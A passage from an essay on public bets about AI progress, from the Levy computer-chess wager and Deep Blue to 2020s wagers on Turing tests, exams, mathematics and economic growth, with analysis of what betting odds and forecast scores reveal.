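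After that he stopped betting, because he could see programs such as Belle improving. He offered a prize instead, $1,000 of his own and $4,000 from Omni, for the first team whose program beat him in a match. Levy dated the offer to after the Cray Blitz match. But Byte had already reported a $5,000 prize from him in December 1978, with a five-year limit, so either he made two offers or he misremembered the date. The prize is weaker evidence than a bet of what Levy expected, because he could lose $1,000 but win nothing, and he said he wanted to remain a target for programmers.

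### Deep Thought, December 1989

Michie, who had lost more than anyone else on the original bet, arranged the match that ended Levy's run. Levy played Deep Thought at the British Computer Society in London on 12 and 13 December 1989 and lost all four games, the third in only 22 moves. Thompson (1990) notes in *ComputerChess History* that Peter Jansen, who moved the pieces for the program, was himself a player of modest standard.

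Levy later said that he had predicted a 4–0 defeat. Ignoring draws, that score is more likely than not only if the program has at least an 84% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 290 points. If he did make the prediction, he thought himself completely outclassed. But Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* quotes Jansen, who wrote nine days after the match that the bookmakers' odds beforehand were "strongly in favor of the 'Man'".

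The odds had some basis. Levy had never lost a match to a program, Kasparov had recently beaten Deep Thought comfortably, and Michie had argued in public that the machine was vulnerable to Levy's style. But bettors may have given too much weight to Levy's record and too little to the fact that he had not played seriously against people for over ten years. Levy also knew more about the programs than they did, and his forecast was better than theirs, although the only record of it is his own recollection from 2005.

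Deep Thought's programmers collected the $5,000. Levy had been unbeaten in matches for 21 years, more than twice as long as the original bet. The defeat does not show when programs overtook him, because he was rusty and nobody had tested him in a match since 1984. Kopec helped him prepare again, and Levy got a very good position in the first game, but the program now searched too far ahead for waiting moves to work.

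### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Levy helped negotiate the contract for Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, IBM's successor to Deep Thought, in Philadelphia in February 1996. According to Harding, he predicted that Kasparov, the world champion, would win 6–0. Deep Blue won the first game, but Kasparov won the match 4–2, a score that implies a rating lead of about 120 points. During the match, Levy compared the program's style with that of the former world champion Bobby Fischer, according to Maclean's (1996).

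Levy correctly predicted that Kasparov would win but greatly underestimated Deep Blue. His forecast of a clean sweep was too confident even by his own later estimate, which put Deep Blue 150 to 200 rating points below Kasparov. Ignoring draws, a lead of that size gives a 12% to 19% chance of winning six games in a row, and the possibility of draws makes a clean sweep even less likely.

In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½. Kasparov avoided his usual openings and tried to exploit the weaknesses of computers, much as Levy had in Toronto, but Harding thinks the plan backfired. In the second game Deep Blue played the kind of slow positional chess that Levy had counted on programs to handle badly. Kasparov resigned that game when he could have drawn it, and he lost the last game after a mistake in the opening. Levy believed Kasparov was still slightly the better player.

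In 1989 Keene reported that Hans Berliner, a leading computer-chess researcher, expected programs to outplay the world champion within four years. Levy had made a better forecast around 1986, when he plotted programs' performance ratings in games against people by year and drew the best-fitting straight line. By his account, extending the line put a program's first match win against the world champion in 1997. The match that year was close, so getting the exact year right was partly luck. When 1997 came, though, Levy did not expect the program to win. He said he had heard too many people predict faster progress than came, and he did not think IBM could improve enough in the fifteen months between the matches.

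## Betting on AI progress from 2002 to 2026

Levy and McCarthy bet to settle an argument at a party. Some economists have since recommended betting to make public argument more honest. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Robin Hanson (1990) complained that academic institutions tend to reward being popular rather than being right. He proposed a market in which scientists would bet money on disputed questions. Its prices would show the current consensus, and funders could pay for research on a question without choosing the researchers or the methods.

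Alex Tabarrok's *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012), which discusses the election forecaster Nate Silver, gave the argument its best-known slogan. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he explained that people who talk carelessly lose more bets, and that the risk of losing also makes people think harder before they speak.

The economist Tyler Cowen feared that a duty to bet would tax ideas in general. Bryan Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that it mainly taxes people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners criticise them. That description may fit a stubborn pundit better than it fits McCarthy, who agreed to a £500 bet within minutes of making a remark over a chessboard.

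### What the odds reveal

A bettor breaks even on average when the chance of winning equals

p = sum risked / (sum risked + sum to be won).

Taking a bet at even odds requires only 50% confidence, so the 1968 stakes did not show how confident McCarthy was. Caplan's bet on AI has the same limitation. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, but he bet at even odds.

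Longer odds reveal more about the beliefs of the side that risks more. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet $20,000 against $2,000 from Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI. Brundage needed about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even. Marcus needed only about 9%, so he could have found the terms favorable even if he expected to lose. In their published agreement, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

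In 2022, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet $500 against $1,500 that AI would reach no more than one of a list of milestones by 2030. Barnett said he would probably lose, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

Bettors can avoid this guesswork by publishing their probabilities. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet that runs to the end of 2026. The man betting on a crash gives himself about a 25% chance of winning, and his opponent gives him about 4%. Both would expect to gain at any odds between 3 to 1 and 24 to 1.

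### Wagers on what machines can do

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the first wager on Long Bets, a site for public long-term bets. In *Bet 1*, Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a computer and with people and try to tell them apart. The $20,000 stakes go to a charity the winner chooses. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview every candidate for two hours, and the computer must, among other things, convince at least two of them that it is human.

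These rules exclude claims based on a few minutes of chat, but they predate modern chatbots. Commenters on *AGI When?*, a prediction-market question, disagree about whether a system would fail because it was trained to be honest or because it was obviously smarter than a person. In October 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus showed an 85% chance of a pass on a question that Barnett (2020) posted in *Longbets series*.

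In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that within three years an AI image model would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly. The model had to get at least three of five descriptions right, with ten attempts at each. Alexander declared victory after three months, but withdrew the claim after readers objected that the pictures still contained mistakes and professional data labellers agreed. He won in 2025 with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

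Caplan and Barnett tried to settle such questions in advance. They agreed their terms in January 2023, just after ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI may take each exam once, and Caplan will grade its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five, and otherwise loses $500.

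Caplan therefore grades the exams that decide whether he has to pay, so the agreement lets Barnett appeal to Tabarrok, who can throw out an unfair exam and substitute an earlier one. If Tabarrok throws out more than four, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back. Under a clause for death or incapacity, Caplan's heirs keep the $500 that Barnett paid in advance.

The terms are less clear about the money. If Barnett wins, Caplan "owes" him $500, but Barnett has already paid Caplan $500. Read literally, the terms would leave Barnett no better off if he won than if the bet were cancelled. Presumably Caplan is meant to return the deposit and pay another $500.

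The exam criteria look sound, and AI improved quickly. Caplan, in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, reports that GPT-4 got the highest score in the class on an exam for a new course, so it could not have seen earlier versions. However, the bet covers six exams and runs until 2029, so one result does not settle it.

Marcus and Brundage left much more to their judges. Under their agreement of 30 December 2024, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

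- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- master the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help
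- write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms
- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. Even if AI completes the other seven, it must still write a prize-worthy book or screenplay or make a major discovery for him to win. People disagree every year about which works deserve prizes, and the agreement gives a panel broad discretion to decide. The panel may also count a task that no system has performed, if it judges that one could have done so with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

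After publication, the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, and the bettors narrowed it to 20 papers that rely mostly on mathematics already in formal libraries.

In early 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. He stood to lose $20,000 or win $2,000, so his expected loss on that estimate was about $16,300. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever won, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. The 91% chance of winning that Brundage needed to break even is therefore only a rough indication of his confidence.

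### A forecast with no money at stake

In early 2022, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave each other their probabilities that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Neither staked money, though people often call this a bet. At even odds, both would have wanted to bet against a gold medal, because both thought it unlikely. At 9 to 1, where the break-even probability is 10%, Yudkowsky could have bet on a gold medal and Christiano against it.

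Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Using probabilities of 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky, the result favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no model had reached it, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. The wording also mattered, because Christiano had given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and, as *Hurtling through 2026* notes, all the models that won gold in 2025 failed on problem six.

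### Wagers made or resolved in 2026

Besiroglu has lost a bet that AI progress would be slow and won another that it would be fast. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the milestones in his 2022 wagers with Barnett, which included an Olympiad gold medal, high scores on mathematics and programming tests, and a robot that could put away dishes. The first deadline was the start of 2026, but Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December.

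In March 2025 Besiroglu bet Litt $250 against $750 that by March 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*. The AI would have to work without mathematical guidance and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt would judge the result. Litt had to be 75% confident of winning to expect to break even, while Besiroglu had to be 25% confident.

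By February 2026 Litt expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced new results on long-standing mathematical problems. No AI-written paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, but Litt told Be Giant, for *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, that the bet's condition would be met very soon. The concession is good evidence that an informed sceptic changed his mind, but weaker evidence about the papers themselves.

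Litt said that models' superhuman abilities in some areas made up for skills they still lacked, whereas he had expected them to do mathematics in a more human way. McCarthy admitted to a similar mistake about chess in the letter he sent with his cheque, although he had expected success too soon and Litt too late.

The largest of these wagers dates from 15–16 August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore doesn't count. AI systems would not count as people, even if official statistics included them in the population.

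MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%, so all three could think that it probably won't happen. To allow for data revisions, the bettors agreed to wait for the government's third estimate of a quarter if its growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%.

The writer Freddie deBoer, who doubts that AI will transform the economy soon, proposed a wager that runs to February 2029. He wins only if every condition on a list holds, including that no official occupational category loses half its jobs. Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gave him about a 60% chance. Kling warned that a tiny occupation could decide the bet, and that deBoer is at a disadvantage because he needs every condition to hold. Ten independent conditions, each 95% likely, would all hold only about 60% of the time.

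| Bettors (AI side first) | Year | Stakes | Break-even for AI side | Who decides | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil and Kapor | 2002 | Equal | 50% | Panel of judges | Open until 2029 |
| Barnett and Caplan | 2023 | $500 / $500 | 50% | Caplan, with appeal | Open until January 2029 |
| Brundage and Marcus | 2024 | $20,000 / $2,000 | 91% | Agreed panel | Open until end of 2027 |
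| Besiroglu and Litt | 2025 | $250 / $750 | 25% | Litt | Litt conceded in August |
| MacAskill's side and Moll's side | 2026 | $60,000 / $240,000 | 20% | US statistics | Open until early 2034 |

### Objections to betting

Vague criteria are the easiest problem to reduce. Levy and McCarthy wrote nothing down, while the growth bettors named the exact data series they would use. But precise criteria can make a bet measure something other than the original disagreement. For example, Moll and Ho would win if AI transformed mathematics or warfare but did not raise output per person by 15% in the time allowed.

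Another difficulty is that people dislike large losses more than they like equal gains. If the value of money to someone rises with its logarithm, each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. Under that assumption, a person with $1 million would need about a 91% chance of winning to accept Brundage's terms. Someone with $25,000 would need about 95%, because losing would take most of what they had. A poorer bettor may refuse a bet that a richer one with the same beliefs accepts. Small stakes largely remove this effect, but they give people less reason to think carefully.

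Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk to bet on his forecast of human-level AI by 2029. He had not replied when they published the offer, but his silence revealed little about his confidence, since $500,000 was trivial to someone so rich.

*Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), by the economist Noah Smith, argues that a bet may also be only one part of a person's finances. For example, an investor with many AI shares might expect fast growth but bet against it as insurance. Tabarrok replied that most bets are too unusual to offset elsewhere, and cited a bet with Caplan about how an expert would answer a question. His reply works for bets on Caplan's exams but less well for bets on economic growth, which affects almost every investment.

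People may also bet to raise money for charity. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* recommends finding a prediction that is almost sure to fail, such as Turkey joining the European Union by 2018, and betting $500 against it so that a chosen charity receives about $1,000. Such a bet shows that someone made a bad prediction, but not that informed people disagree.

Kozdrowicki's default in 1978 shows the risk of relying on a bettor's promise to pay. Barnett removed that risk for Caplan by paying him in advance. The growth bettors set no money aside and rely on their reputations, although Ho alone could owe $200,000. Their bet is public, so defaulting would be more embarrassing than it was for Kozdrowicki.

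Prepayment ties up money that could earn interest. At 5% interest, Barnett's $500 would have grown to about $670 in six years, so if a win brings him $1,000, he needs a 67% chance of winning to break even, rather than 50%. Caplan wrote that the terms already compensated Barnett for expected inflation, but it is hard to see how, with $500 on each side. The growth bettors instead kept their money until the bet was settled and linked the payment to consumer prices. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu had offered another solution, a series of two-year contracts leading up to the final date.

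Bets on human extinction are harder to arrange because nobody could collect afterward. Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this in 2017 by reversing the order of payment. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. This amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who wanted to borrow at that rate might accept the bet without expecting disaster, so the terms are weak evidence of Yudkowsky's exact probability.

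### What one result can prove

Even a well-designed bet produces only one result. Suppose, for illustration, that a program had a 60% chance of beating Levy by 1978 if AI progress was fast, and a 5% chance if it was slow. Levy's chance of winning was then 40% under fast progress and 95% under slow progress, so his win favours slow progress by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4 to 1.

Someone who had thought fast and slow progress equally likely should then put the probability of slow progress at about 70%, but someone who had been 80% confident of fast progress should still favour it, at about 63%. A win for the program would have been much stronger evidence, favouring fast progress by 0.60/0.05, or 12 to 1.

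It takes many bets to distinguish a forecaster's skill from luck. A forecaster who picks the right side of even-odds bets 60% of the time would need about 150 independent bets before her record typically favoured skill over coin-tossing by 20 to 1, and few people make that many bets on AI in a lifetime.

Published probabilities are easier to collect than bets and contain more information. The Brier score, a common way to grade them, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and averages the results over all the questions. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, Yudkowsky's 16% scores 0.71 and Christiano's 8% scores 0.85. Forecasters do not have to bet money, though they may answer carelessly without a stake.

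Surveys also have a selection problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey on benchmarks, revenue, cyberattacks and public opinion whose respondents tended to be junior and to expect advanced AI fairly soon. Errors can also be correlated across questions. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasters will underestimate many benchmark scores at once, so those misses are not independent evidence.

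### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

That caution applies to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scored 18 months of predictions in October. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that treating their six-month forecasts as six to 18 months would have worked well.

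Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He also forecast 23% on a programming benchmark by the end of 2026, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. He had expected progress to fall between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but it followed the faster one. Three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the two that missed were too low.

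Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revised her views even sooner. In January she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model then could do this with tasks of about five hours. By early March the figure was about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was rough, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but it was for a model released only two and a half months after the previous leader.

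Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, AI 2027, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. People underestimated AI's abilities more than its effects on the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

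The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would be about 28 years early. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. McCarthy and Michie made the opposite error in 1968 by expecting progress too soon, as Simon had when he expected a computer chess champion by 1967, 30 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.
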